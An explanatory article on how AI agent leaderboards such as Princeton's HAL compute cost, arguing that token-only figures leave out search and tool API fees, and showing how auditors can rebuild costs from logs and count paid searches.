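# Counting search and tool API fees in agent cost leaderboards

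## How agents are ranked by cost, and where search fees enter

An agent leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI agents by the share of benchmark tasks they complete, and often also by what the run cost. An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can use tools, such as a web search or a code interpreter. Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, a fragment of text about four characters long, and charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Searches can carry a separate fee. A cost computed from tokens alone leaves out these fees, and the amount left out varies because some agents search far more than others.

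Each row on an agent cost leaderboard describes a *configuration*, meaning one model with one scaffold and one set of settings and tools. The *scaffold* is the prompts, tools and control logic that turn the model into an agent. The *harness* is the software that runs agents on the benchmark and records their scores, tokens and costs. Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (*HAL*) lists configurations for nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, where agents operate web pages, it lists the scaffold SeeAct with OpenAI's GPT-5 at 42.3% accuracy for $171.07, and the scaffold Browser-Use with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 at 40.0% for $1,577.26. Both models date from 2025, and the Princeton team has paused adding new ones. The two rows differ in both model and scaffold, so comparing them doesn't show which one accounts for the ninefold difference in cost.

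### Why cost entered agent evaluation

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues for reporting cost alongside accuracy, because ranking agents by accuracy alone rewards unlimited spending. Language models' answers are partly random, so calling the same model several times and keeping the best or most common answer raises accuracy without improving the agent's design. If the task includes a way to check answers, such as the test cases in programming problems, an agent can retry until one passes. The paper's example is AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, whose accuracy rose from close to zero on a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million.

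They tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by comparing three published agent architectures (LDB, LATS and Reflexion) with very simple baselines. One baseline, "warming", calls GPT-4 up to five times until the code passes the example tests, with slightly more randomness on later tries. Another, "escalation", starts with a cheap model and moves to more expensive ones for the problems it fails. Over five runs each, warming averaged 93.2% accuracy at $2.45 for the whole set. LATS, which searches through alternative solutions, averaged 88.0% with the same model at $134.50. No architecture was significantly more accurate than warming, and none of the papers introducing the three architectures gave cost as a headline figure.

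### The Pareto frontier and the convex hull

Each configuration can be plotted as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. These points have no single order from best to worst, so the usual summary is the *Pareto frontier*. A configuration is on the frontier if no other configuration is at least as cheap and at least as accurate, and strictly better on one of the two. Three of the HumanEval agents illustrate this.

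| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, one call per problem | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |

Each agent in the table costs more and solves more than the one above it, so all three are on the frontier. A fourth agent, which retries GPT-4 without raising the randomness, scored 92.0% for $2.51. It is not on the frontier because warming is cheaper and more accurate.

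The stricter *convex hull frontier* keeps only configurations that no random mixture of two others can beat on accuracy at the same cost. Kapoor and colleagues note that this also removes the single GPT-4 call. Suppose a user sends each problem to warming with probability *p* and to escalation otherwise. The expected cost of the set is 2.45*p* + 0.27(1 − *p*) dollars and the expected accuracy is 93.2*p* + 85.0(1 − *p*) per cent, so the mixtures lie on the straight line between the two points. At *p* = 0.76, the mixture costs $1.93, the same as GPT-4, and solves 91.2% of the problems, compared with GPT-4's average of 89.6% and its best of 90.9% over five runs. A mixture can also match GPT-4's average accuracy for about $1.49.

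The justification is good for a firm that runs thousands of tasks and cares about the average. It is weaker for someone with a single question, who gets one agent or the other, not a mixture, and for a team that would have to maintain two scaffolds to save a few cents. Both may reasonably prefer the plain frontier.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, the paper behind the Princeton board, draw the hull and add the origin to it because anyone can decline to deploy an agent and get zero accuracy for zero dollars. The first segment from the origin then ends at the configuration with the lowest *cost-of-pass*, the expected spend per correct answer, calculated as the cost per attempt divided by the success rate. On average, less than a third of the tested models lie on the frontier of a given benchmark, so a modest change in how the harness computes cost can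 matter a good deal to whoever holds a place there.

### One research question, step by step

Tokens accounted for nearly all the cost of running the HumanEval agents, so the 2024 paper defined an agent's variable cost, the part that recurs with every run, by its numbers of input and output tokens. The paper also tested agents that fetch Wikipedia passages to answer multi-step questions, but its definition has no separate term for retrieval calls. When an agent does research on the open web, the search fees this definition omits can add noticeably to the cost.

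In this example, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 has to answer one factual question. Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. The agent searches, opens a page, drafts an answer, then searches again to check the draft. Each pass of the model is a "turn", and at every turn the model receives the whole conversation so far. The fetched page adds 2,500 tokens, the figure Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation gives for an average page. The other token counts are assumed round numbers, including 5,000 for each set of search results.

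| Turn | Tokens read | Tokens written | Tool fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the prompt, asks for a search | 2,000 | 100 | one search |
| 2. Reads the results, asks for a page | 7,100 | 100 | none for this fetch |
| 3. Reads the page, drafts an answer, asks for a second search | 9,700 | 900 | one search |
| 4. Reads the new results, gives the final answer | 15,600 | 500 | none |
| Whole run | 34,400 | 1,600 | two searches |

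The two middle columns add up to a *token cost* of 8.5 cents, with 6.9 cents for reading and 1.6 for writing. The last column holds the *tool fees*, which a vendor charges for a search, page fetch or other call, separately from the tokens that its result adds. Suppose the agent uses *hosted search*, which the model provider runs inside its own service and bills on the same invoice, at one cent per search. The *all-in cost* of the run is then 10.5 cents, but a board that reports *token-only cost* shows 8.5 cents.

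A search therefore costs money twice. The fee falls due once, when the search runs, while the results join the conversation and the model reads them again on every later turn. In the example the first search brings in 5,000 tokens, the model reads them on turns 2, 3 and 4, and those 15,000 tokens cost 3 cents, three times the fee. Anthropic's *Web search tool* documentation describes exactly this arrangement: a charge per search, plus results that count as input tokens both during further searching and in later turns. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list has the same two parts for its standard web search. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, call tokens and tool calls "inherently coupled" and write the cost of a question as

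total cost = token cost + Σ (calls to tool *i* × price per call of tool *i*).

The sum runs over the agent's tools, which in the study are a search engine and a page reader. An extra search raises both terms of the formula. The second term rises by a fixed amount, while the increase in the first depends on how long the results are and how early in the run they arrive.

Caching can lower an agent's token cost but not its search fees. A provider can store text it has already processed and charge less when the model reads it again. For Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic charges a quarter more than the normal reading price to store text and a tenth of the normal price to reread it. For Claude Opus 5.5, rereading costs a twentieth of the normal price. If the agent above caches everything, its token cost falls from 8.5 cents to about 5.9. The search fees stay at 2 cents, so the share of the bill that a token-only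 figure leaves out rises from 19% to 25%.

Search fees and the token charges for search results can also vary separately. With newer versions of its search tool, Anthropic lets the model write code that filters results before they enter the conversation, which saves tokens but doesn't change the search fee. OpenAI still lists an older search tool that, with some models, has a higher fee and no charge for content tokens. In that case, a leaderboard that counts only billed tokens would miss the entire cost of those searches.

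### What a check costs

The second search in the example is a *verification call*, a tool call that the agent makes to check a candidate answer rather than to find one. The two kinds of call look alike in a log. If the agent had submitted its draft at turn 3, the token cost would have been 4.8 cents, with one search fee. The check adds 3.7 cents in tokens and 1 cent in fees. A token-only board omits the fee but still counts most of the cost of the check, roughly four fifths without caching and about 2.3 of 3.3 cents with it. About half of the uncached token charge comes from rereading the earlier conversation.

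Agents can also check an answer without calling a tool. In Liu and colleagues' framework, the model goes back through the conditions in the question and marks each as satisfied, contradicted or unverifiable on the evidence it has already gathered. This step uses tokens but incurs no tool fee. A leaderboard that counts only tokens therefore includes the full cost of this kind of check but only part of the cost of checking with a new search, which favours agents that search.

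### Which bill belongs on the axis

Charts of accuracy against cost now include agents that mainly search. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) plots the factual quality of answers against dollars per query for language models and "deep research" agents, which gather and summarise sources at length. Two of the four systems on its frontier for overall factual accuracy are OpenAI deep research models.

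The choice of cost axis can change which agents appear on the frontier. Kapoor and colleagues drew their 2025 charts with both dollars and token counts. Claude Opus 4.1, the most expensive model they tested, was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks and on the dollar frontier in one. Adding tool fees moves each point to the right by the number of calls times the price per call without changing its height, so agents that search heavily move furthest.

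Kapoor and colleagues argued in 2024 that dollar costs are unhelpful to researchers comparing models, because prices change and favour firms with economies of scale, but are what developers need to know when choosing an agent for a product. This supports counting search fees for developers, who pay for searches as well as tokens. Kapoor and colleagues also showed that a benchmark's costs can differ from a user's. NovelQA asks a model many questions about a novel at once, and in that setting looking up relevant passages costs about half as much as feeding in the entire book. For users who ask their questions one at a time, it costs less than a twentieth as much. Their remedy for changing prices was to publish token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recompute the cost at current rates. Leaderboards could publish tool-call counts in the same way.

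The horizontal axis could show the charge for tokens, the full amount the benchmark's operators paid, or what a given user would pay at their own search vendor's prices. These can differ widely for an agent that searches often. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent on Gemini 2.5 Pro made about 14 searches per question, and they reported an average cost of 9.9 cents for tokens and tools combined. At one cent per search, the searches alone would have cost about 14 cents.

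## Finding out which costs a leaderboard counts

A dollar figure on a leaderboard may cover only tokens or everything the operators paid for, and it is rarely clear from the cost column's heading which is meant. Outsiders can usually find out by reading the formula for the column, then the operators' list of limitations, then the code and price list that produce the total. They can then try to reproduce the published cost of a configuration that searches a lot, using tokens alone. The reading takes little time. Reproducing the cost requires logs and some arithmetic, but it tests the published numbers directly, while the reading mostly tests descriptions of them.

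HAL suits a worked example because the Princeton team has published its method, limitations, code and logs. For the 2025 paper, Kapoor and colleagues ran 21,730 rollouts, each one agent's attempt at one task, with nine models on nine benchmarks. The rollouts cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 each on average. At one cent per search, an average rollout would need about 18 searches for the fees to add a tenth to its cost. Costs varied widely between benchmarks. One pass through a benchmark cost $13 on average for ScienceAgentBench, where agents analyse data, and over $450 for Online Mind2Web.

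### The formula and its labels

Kapoor and colleagues calculated dollar costs from token counts and per-token prices as of 24 September 2025. Those prices range from $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens for Gemini 2.0 Flash to $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1. Their description of the method gives no price for searches or page fetches.

The board's own labels are less clear. One of its nine benchmarks is GAIA, which tests web browsing, reasoning and the use of other tools; HAL uses the 165 questions in the public validation set. A note on HAL's page *GAIA Benchmark* defines the cost column as the total API cost of running the agent on all tasks. Search vendors, like model providers, sell access through APIs (connections that let one program use another's service), so "total API cost" could include searches. But the caption to the page's chart of accuracy against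 cost uses the term "token cost", and readers can change the token prices in a panel to update the totals and charts. HAL's pages for individual models, such as *Claude Opus 4 (May 2025)*, list input and output token prices under the heading "Token Pricing".

A reader can check whether a total includes fees other than token charges by setting every token price in the panel to zero. Any amount left must be another fee. A total of zero is weaker evidence that there are no other fees, because the panel may recalculate the whole figure from token counts and drop a fee that the original included.

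The formula should also cover every model in the scaffold. HAL lists one primary model per row, but some agents also use a second model to read images or an embedding model, which turns text into numbers so that the agent can look up similar passages. *GAIA Benchmark* describes the tokens of these secondary models as relatively few. They still belong in the token cost, and a board that priced only the primary model would omit them whether or not it counted search fees.

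### What the limitations mention

One of HAL's stated limitations concerns cost. SWE-Agent, the scaffold HAL uses for repairing software, caches text to save money, but HAL calculated its cost at the full token price, without the caching discount. Kapoor and colleagues planned to correct this in the next update. The other limitations cover matters such as public test questions, shortened benchmarks, missing combinations of model and scaffold, and unreliable timings, but not search fees.

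If a leaderboard's list of limitations doesn't mention search and tool fees, that is weak evidence that its costs leave them out. The operators may have overlooked the fees, thought them too small to mention, or had none to pay. The last explanation is quite plausible for parts of HAL. Some agents on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, searched through DuckDuckGo, which agents can usually query without a paid key, and at least one run hit the tool's rate limit. On AssistantBench, a benchmark of web errands, agents using the Browser-Use scaffold can open a search engine in a browser and click on a result, as one does with Bing in an example from the paper. These searches have no fee per call, and nearly all their cost comes from the tokens in the pages the agent reads. HAL therefore doesn't necessarily understate the cost of every agent that uses the web.

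HAL's acknowledged omission of cache discounts overstates the cost of SWE-Agent on software repair. If HAL also omits search fees, it would understate the cost of agents that buy searches. The two errors would not cancel, because they affect different benchmarks and HAL ranks agents on each benchmark separately.

The acknowledgements are also worth checking. OpenAI gave the team credits for evaluating OpenAI models, and Princeton University now thanks Google for credits too. HAL's dollar figures are therefore list prices applied to token counts, which can differ from what the team paid. This matters for search fees because a leaderboard that uses a price list misses any fee that isn't on the list, while one that uses invoices counts the fee as long as the right invoice is included.

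### The harness and the search vendor

HAL's harness uses Weave, a monitoring tool from Weights & Biases, for logging. Weave captures tool calls as well as model calls, along with their settings and the usage that the provider reports, so the logs should include HAL's searches. The harness attaches a task identifier to each call, so anyone with the logs can group the calls by benchmark task.

Weights & Biases' *Track costs* explains that Weave calculates dollar costs by taking the number of tokens from the provider's response and applying a built-in price for the model. If the model has no built-in price, the user has to supply its name, a price per prompt token and a price per completion token, and can also set the date the price takes effect. The sample code for totalling a project's spending adds up only the costs of prompt and completion tokens. A search can therefore appear in the log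 with no dollar amount.

Weave's standard calculation also misses hosted search fees, because it is based on token counts rather than the provider's invoice. An operator relying on it would publish a token-only cost, even if they assumed the model bill was complete because one company provides both the search and the model.

Weave is a logging tool, so its documentation can't show whether the harness adds other charges to Weave's total before writing the result. HAL's code is public, so an auditor can check the function that writes the total cost of a run. If this function uses only token counts and token prices, and the price list has entries only for models, the cost is token-only. If the function also reads the number of tool calls, the auditor should look for the price it applies and the date of that price.

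It also helps to know who sells the searches. For GAIA, HAL's task-specific scaffold is Open Deep Research, an open-source research agent from Hugging Face. Under Hugging Face's setup instructions, whoever runs the agent chooses one of two services, SerpApi or Serper, and supplies a key for the agent's Google search tool. The vendor charges the holder of that key, so the fee goes to a separate account from the model charges. HAL's short description of the scaffold mentions web search but no vendor, so readers can't tell from it which price applied to these runs or whether the team paid it. A team that submits results from such an agent could clear this up by naming the vendor and the plan.

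### Rebuilding a row from its tokens

The rebuild needs a formula that handles caching correctly, since a wrong cache price can easily look like a hidden fee. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, give one that they used to recalculate HAL's costs:

*C* = (*I* − *R* − *W*) *p*<sub>I</sub> + *R p*<sub>R</sub> + *W p*<sub>W</sub> + *O p*<sub>O</sub>

*I* is the number of input tokens, including cached ones, and *O* is the number of output tokens. *R* is the number of tokens the model read from the cache, and *W* is the number it wrote to the cache. Each *p* is the matching price per token. Subtracting *R* and *W* from *I* leaves the tokens the provider charged at the normal input price.

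For example, the four-turn research run in the previous section used 8.5 cents of tokens and made two searches. If a leaderboard reports 10.5 cents for this run, the 2 cents beyond the token cost come to one cent for each search in the log, which matches the vendor's price. If it reports 8.5 cents, the figure doesn't include the search fees.

Now suppose the agent cached everything, so its true token cost was 5.9 cents, but the board charged full token prices, as HAL did for SWE-Agent. The board reports 8.5 cents and the rebuild gives 5.9, leaving a remainder of 2.6 cents. That is more than the two searches cost, yet none of it is a search fee, so one remainder is weak evidence of whether the board counts search fees. With several runs of the same model, the auditor can check whether the remainder grows with the number of searches. If it grows by about one cent per search, the board very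 probably counts the fee. If it stays near zero regardless of the number of searches, the board very probably leaves the fee out.

Search fees are easier to detect in a leaderboard row for a cheap model than in one for an expensive model. Open Deep Research is a research agent, but its GAIA run with Claude Opus 4 cost $1,686.07, or $10.22 per question. If it made ten searches per question at one cent each, the fees would come to $16.50 for all 165 questions, about 1% of the total, and a small error in the token prices could hide them. HAL lists its own general-purpose scaffold, the HAL Generalist Agent, with DeepSeek V3 at $4.97 for the same questions, about 3 cents each. Ten paid searches per question would raise that total to $21.47, more than four times as much, and an auditor could hardly miss the difference. Ten is an assumed number, and the agent may have searched less or for free.

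Cheap models are also where leaving out fees could distort a ranking most. *GAIA Benchmark* marks the DeepSeek V3 run as Pareto optimal, while *HF Open Deep Research*, HAL's page for the Open Deep Research scaffold, lists 15 models and no Pareto-optimal runs. The Generalist Agent's search tool is therefore the more important one to check when assessing HAL's GAIA frontier.

An auditor who lacks the time to rebuild a whole run can rebuild a sample of its tasks, but the sample should be random. Srinivasan and Menzies tested this on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a set of software repair tasks. Attempts cost an average of $4.38 on tasks that fewer than 30% of runs solved, and $2.59 on tasks that between 30% and 70% solved. When they estimated the cost of the full benchmark from the second group alone, the median estimate was 20.4% too low. With randomly chosen tasks, it was 1.5% too low.

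### What a rebuild of HAL found

Srinivasan and Menzies extracted 58,197 records, each covering one run on one task, from 379 of HAL's 380 public log archives, and used their formula to rebuild costs from token charges. For 333 runs they had both a published cost and a rebuilt one. The median ratio of published to rebuilt cost was 1.00, so token charges alone reproduce the published cost of a typical HAL run.

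Part of this agreement follows from the method, because Srinivasan and Menzies derived many of the token prices by finding the rates that fit HAL's own recorded costs. For 14 model identifiers, this recovered the exact input and output rates. A search fee that varied from run to run would have disturbed the fit, so the recorded costs of those runs probably include no such fee. However, they were not testing for search fees, and the costs would fit just as well if the agents had bought no searches.

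Some published costs were far from the rebuilt ones. The ratio of published to rebuilt cost was 5.00 at the 95th percentile and 11.7 at the maximum, and the explanations given for these gaps do not involve search. In two runs with Anthropic models, the calculation appears, from the logged totals, to have counted cached tokens twice. HAL reported $489.29 for one run, compared with a rebuilt cost of $41.76, and $1,789.67 for the other, compared with $180.13. The team had run one of these configurations about five hours earlier, with a similar rebuilt cost but a very different published one.

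Old prices explain another group. For 16 runs with OpenAI's o3, HAL's recorded costs reflect $10 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, five times the later rates of $2 and $8. Together with the two cache errors, that makes 18 of the 333 runs, or 5.4%, which would account for a 95th percentile of exactly 5. Kapoor and colleagues mention the price cut in their paper. Even when a leaderboard's price list is dated, some rows may use other prices.

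Missing search fees can be much smaller than these errors. The cache error that was larger relative to the true cost added $447.53 to a run of 50 tasks. Search fees of one cent each would add as much only if the agent ran almost 900 searches per task. An auditor of a coding benchmark should probably check the cache accounting first. But on GAIA with a cheap model, ten searches per question could matter more than any plausible error in the token price.

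Srinivasan and Menzies state that the rebuilt costs cover token spending and exclude hosting, external tools and human review. GAIA is one of the seven benchmarks they analyse in detail, so their GAIA frontier also covers only token costs, though with cleaner prices. On this frontier, they found that seven of the nine steps from one run to the next more expensive one brought no statistically clear gain in accuracy. The runs may not be equally good, but when a benchmark can't separate two agents by accuracy, the choice between them depends largely on cost, and an omitted fee can change that choice.

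HAL's reported costs appear to include only tokens. The method uses per-token prices, the chart's caption refers to token cost, the logging tool prices only tokens by default, and token costs alone reproduce the cost of a typical run. The exclusion of search fees is still an inference, because HAL's published method does not explicitly rule them out.

Princeton University now counts 26,597 rollouts on HAL, almost 4,900 more than in the paper. It advertises the harness's "detailed cost tracking of token usage", which fits the reading above. The team has paused adding new models and now measures how reliable agents are, so for someone choosing an agent today, the dollar column is best treated as a historical record.

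### The case for token-only cost

One reason a leaderboard can reasonably leave out tool fees is to keep costs comparable. Two teams could run Open Deep Research with the same model and get identical behaviour, then report different costs because one had a cheaper contract with its search vendor. Token prices vary less between buyers who pay a provider's list price, and a single price list lets readers compare every configuration on the same basis. Srinivasan and Menzies rebuilt HAL's costs to allow this kind of comparison, and they warn against reading the results as past invoices or as quotes for future work.

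Token costs are also fairly easy to reproduce. Anyone with the logs can multiply the token counts by a new price list, which is how the o3 runs were repriced from five times the current rate. But 42 of the runs that Srinivasan and Menzies extracted had no recoverable token records, and scaffolds with several models did not always record enough information to assign cached tokens correctly. An operator who already struggles to log tokens may not want to track a second set of prices.

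The defence is strongest for coding. SWE-Agent reads and edits files and runs tests, and vendors don't charge for these actions. Srinivasan and Menzies base their conclusions about software maintenance on SWE-bench alone, where excluding external tools probably changes very little. Coding agents do incur other costs that token prices don't cover. HAL ran its evaluations on up to hundreds of rented virtual machines, some with graphics processors. A total based on token prices leaves out that rent, so it understates the operator's full bill even if there are almost no tool fees to count.

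The defence is much weaker for benchmarks built around search. A common price list could include a price per search as well as per token, which would keep configurations comparable regardless of each team's contract. Reproducing the result would then require the number of calls, which tools such as Weave already log. A board could still publish token cost alone, but it would need to label the column "token cost" and state that search fees are extra, because a reader who sees "total cost" next to a research agent will reasonably assume it includes searches.

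### Accounting rules on other boards

Many agent evaluations have no cost column. In 2025, Kapoor and colleagues compared HAL with six other leaderboards and frameworks. AgentBench, AgentBoard, AgentGym and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect had no cost comparison. BrowserGym, a framework for web agents, reported costs only as sums over all its benchmarks. Galileo's leaderboard for tool use did compare costs. Kapoor and colleagues gave a "yes" for explicit accounting in either tokens or dollars, so a "yes" doesn't show that a leaderboard's costs include tool fees.

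Agent Arena bases its cost figures on real use. Its operator, Arena, analysed more than 1.7 million sessions in which people gave work to agents. It divides each session into tasks, which may each take several exchanges with the user, and reports each model's cost per task. Later tasks in a session cost more because the conversation has grown, even if the model is no less efficient, and people stay longer with some models than with others. Arena therefore counts at most the first three tasks in a session. Its chart of performance against cost lets readers choose the 25th, 50th or 95th percentile of cost per task.

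The three-task limit also excludes some of the cost of rereading search results in later tasks. Arena's explanation of its method discusses growing context and token use but doesn't mention including or excluding fees for searches or other tools. Arena could be working from invoices that include these fees or from token counts that don't.

The question matters for this board because Arena's tasks include research. Arena puts everyday research in its "Chat" category and professional research in "Work", which covers 69.1% of tasks. One sample prompt asks for a deep search of news, studies and social media about chronic fatigue syndrome. Arena also shows output tokens per task and a cost per million tokens, but readers can't calculate the cost of a task from these figures, because much of an agent's bill comes from the text it reads. The simplest way to find out is to ask the operator whether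 the cost per task comes from invoices or token counts, and whether it includes searches.

*The Open Agent Leaderboard* describes itself as comparing whole agent systems on both quality and cost, and lists the tools an agent can use among the things that affect both. Two entries on such a leaderboard may differ mainly in how much they search. But saying that cost is reported doesn't specify which costs are counted, so the audit has to start with the cost formula, as it did for HAL.

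The table lists the rules that the evidence above supports. The last row is a research study, included because its formula has a separate term for tool calls.

| Cost figure | Basis | Tool fees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAL | Token counts at list prices | Excluded | Inferred from the method and the rebuild, not stated outright |
| Srinivasan and Menzies' rebuild of HAL | Token counts at standardised prices | Excluded | Stated outright |
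| Agent Arena | Cost per task, first three tasks of a session | Does not say | Method mentions neither counting nor excluding them |
| Liu and colleagues' experiments | Token cost plus calls at a price per call | Counted | Stated in the formula |

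## Counting the tool calls in a run

Counting the paid searches in a run can be harder than finding their price, because vendors don't all charge for the same thing, and a log can omit a paid search or list it twice.

### Choosing the unit

Liu and colleagues gave their agents a search tool that accepts several queries at once and returns the top ten results for each. When an agent sends five queries together, an operator could count one call, five queries or fifty results. At one cent per unit, the fee would be 1, 5 or 50 cents.

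The study's instructions to the agent say that each query uses one unit of the search budget and each web address uses one unit of a separate budget for reading pages, but the study's pseudocode adds one unit per tool call. The published results seem to follow the instructions, because one table gives 14.24 as the average number of searches and another gives it as the average number of queries. Someone who repeated the experiment and counted calls could get a much lower number, because the instructions suggest sending three to five queries at a time while at least 70% of the budget remains. In batches of five, 14 queries take only three calls.

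To calculate a cost, the operator needs to know which unit the vendor bills. Anthropic counts each hosted search as one use, however many results it returns. CustomGPT, which sells custom chatbots, deducts searches from a monthly allowance of "queries". According to its page *Web Search cost and reporting*, a user's question uses one query and each web search uses two more, so a question that needs one search uses three queries.

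Pages are an awkward unit because they vary widely in length. Liu and colleagues took an average across all their experiments and charged the same small fee for every page read. This makes runs easy to compare, but it can understate the cost of an agent that opens unusually long pages.

A harness should record the vendor and count calls, queries, pages and results separately, because billing units differ between vendors and can change. If the log has only the number of calls, nobody can recover how many queries they contained.

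The total number of tool calls is a poor substitute for the number of paid calls, since many tools are free. In a test of coding agents, Liu and colleagues counted about 46 command-line calls per task, and the cost they reported covered only tokens. The number of turns is also a poor substitute, because some scaffolds put many tool calls into one turn while others make roughly one call at a time. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, a test of agents that audit hospital records, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran DeepSeek V4 Pro with three scaffolds on the same 148 cases. The model took 14 turns per case with two of the scaffolds and 52 with the third, although accuracy differed by at most 4.1 percentage points.

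### Paid searches missing from the log

The harness doesn't run hosted searches itself, so its list of tool calls may omit them. The evidence of these searches is in the provider's response, so the harness has to save that response in full.

Searches can also go uncounted when an agent runs them from code. An agent with access to a command line can write a short script that sends twenty queries to a search vendor, and the log will show one command. Chatrath and colleagues report such undercounting in their own figures. They counted only "typed" tool calls, meaning calls that the model makes in the structured format its scaffold provides. Their count therefore omits calls made through a command line or code, as happens in some scaffolds.

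Their results show how such a count could mislead. With the Codex scaffold, GPT-5.5 made a median of 48 typed calls per case and GPT-5.6 Sol made 16. Sol may have looked up less or made more of its calls from code. Chatrath and colleagues advise treating these numbers as a rough index of effort and comparing them only between systems that record calls in the same way. They had switched off web search, so any calls missing from the count were lookups in patient records, which had no search fee. On a benchmark with paid search, missing calls would lower the reported cost.

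The remedy is to count requests as they leave the agent's environment. An operator can send all search traffic through one server that logs each query, and keep the search vendor's API key on that server so scripts can't bypass it. *CliniCARE-Bench* already uses most of this setup for patient data, which agents can reach only through a server that holds the credentials.

The count should also include searches by sub-agents. A main agent may hand part of a question to a second agent, which makes ten searches. If the two agents keep separate logs, the main log may show only the handover. The harness should give both logs the same run identifier and add up their searches.

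Chatrath and colleagues report medians for tool calls and means for cost. An operator who wants a benchmark's total search fee needs the total or mean number of calls, because multiplying the median by the number of tasks gives too little weight to a few runs with hundreds of searches.

### Failed, repeated and cached searches

A failed search may or may not cost money. Anthropic doesn't charge for a hosted search that ends in an error. With an outside vendor, a request can time out on the agent's side after the vendor has processed and charged for it. If the scaffold then retries, the operator pays for two searches to get one set of results.

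The all-in cost should include every search the vendor charged for, including such retries, because some scaffolds retry far more readily than others and their users will pay for that. There is also a reasonable case for leaving retries out, since a network fault on the day of the test has little to do with the agent. The leaderboard should therefore publish the number of retries beside the cost, so that readers can see when a bad connection raised it.

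How to count cached searches depends on whether a scaffold's users would also avoid the fee. If the scaffold saves results and reuses them later in the same run, its users would get the same saving, so the repeated search should count as zero. An operator may also keep a shared cache while testing many configurations on the same questions. The operator then pays for a search only for the first configuration that makes it, so each configuration's recorded cost depends on the order of testing. The operator should charge each configuration for the searches that would have incurred a fee without the shared cache.

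Logs can also contain the same event more than once. Chatrath and colleagues found that some scaffolds' log formats duplicate tool results, and they removed the duplicates before passing the logs to the model that graded them. An operator can avoid counting duplicates by giving each request a unique identifier and counting each identifier once. Matching on query text can undercount paid calls, because an agent may send the same query twice and incur a fee each time.

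The agent's cost should exclude the cost of grading its answers. In *CliniCARE-Bench*, GPT-5.5 was both one of the tested models and the main grading model, so a bill sorted only by model would mix the two costs. Chatrath and colleagues excluded the grading costs. If a grader searches the web to check answers, it should use its own API key for the search service. But grading that is part of the agent's work should count. One of Liu and colleagues' agents uses a model to choose the best of several candidate answers before submitting one, and any searches made for that choice belong in the agent's cost.

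### Where providers report hosted searches

The three largest providers of hosted search report it in different parts of their responses.

| Provider | Where to look | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `web_search_call` items in the output | Items whose action is `search` |
| Anthropic | `web_search_requests`, under `server_tool_use` in the usage data | The number given |
| Google | `webSearchQueries` in the grounding metadata | Queries or prompts, depending on the model |

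Counting every OpenAI `web_search_call` item can overstate the number of billable calls. Each item records an action, and search actions incur the fee, according to an answer in the OpenAI developer forum thread *How can I accurately know the number of times web_search tool is used in a single response api call?* The invoice lists these search actions on a line called "web search tool calls".

Even a careful count may not match the bill. In another thread on the forum, *Heads up*, a user says the usage data showed one search where OpenAI charged for three. One user's unverified account doesn't justify multiplying every count by three. Anyone who suspects the same problem can make a known number of searches with a new key and compare that number with the number billed.

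Anthropic directly reports the number of tool calls in each response, so the harness has to add up the counts across a run. When a response is streamed, the later usage figures are running totals, so the harness should keep only the last one for that response.

Google lists the text of the queries. It has charged for search by the prompt with older Gemini models and by the query with newer ones. If a model sends four queries to answer one prompt, that is one billable unit under the older rule and four under the newer one. Changing the model can therefore change the number of billable units in the same log.

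### What common cost trackers record

Many operators rely on a tracking tool to count tool calls. Weave records the calls but by default calculates costs only for tokens. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, records each tool call as a separate event and totals token usage for each model. An operator can count the agent's searches from those events, but has to check the model's responses for hosted searches.

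LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets one program use many model providers. Its *Web Search* page lists cost tracking as supported for hosted search from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. Its price file can hold a cost per query for each model, with separate prices for small, medium and large amounts of search text. Users can also set a cost per query for searches bought from an outside vendor, and LiteLLM's logs show the cost of calls to each search tool.

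The price settings for search tools need checking. LiteLLM uses the default in its price file if the operator leaves a tool's price blank, but treats the tool as free if the operator enters zero. Someone who enters zero because they don't yet know the price will get a log that lists every search but records no fees.

LiteLLM can also intercept a model's web search request and send it to another vendor. The example in LiteLLM's *Web Search Integration* uses an OpenAI model with Perplexity's search. Perplexity charges for that search, so the fee won't appear on OpenAI's invoice.

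Support for search fees in LiteLLM has also had gaps. CodSpeed (2026), a service that measures software performance, lists a fix titled "Anthropic web search cost not tracked for Chat Completions". Chat Completions is one of the request formats that LiteLLM accepts. CodSpeed also lists work to extract the number of searches from Gemini responses and to store each model's billing unit, both needed to apply Google's two rules. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.87.5* say it fixed the cost calculation, which had failed on some Anthropic responses that included web search and arrived in pieces. The same release began recording partial spending when a response breaks off early.

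Kapoor and colleagues found bugs in both Weave and LiteLLM while building HAL, and helped to fix them. Two runs with identical searches could have different recorded costs if the operator updated LiteLLM between them. A leaderboard should therefore publish the version of its tracker along with its costs.

Other trackers list a search price without applying it. Hazy Research's *Cost Tracking* page describes IPW, a tool from a Stanford laboratory that measures the cost and energy use of language models. The page lists a price per search for Tavily, a search vendor, but its cost formula includes only input and output tokens. IPW also returns a cost of zero for any model missing from its price tables, so a zero can mean either that the model ran on the operator's own computer or that nobody has entered its price yet.

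### A worked log

The following log is invented, but a research agent could produce each event in it. The agent uses the model provider's hosted search and also buys searches from an outside vendor. The provider charges one cent for each completed search and nothing for opening pages. The vendor charges one cent for each query it processes.

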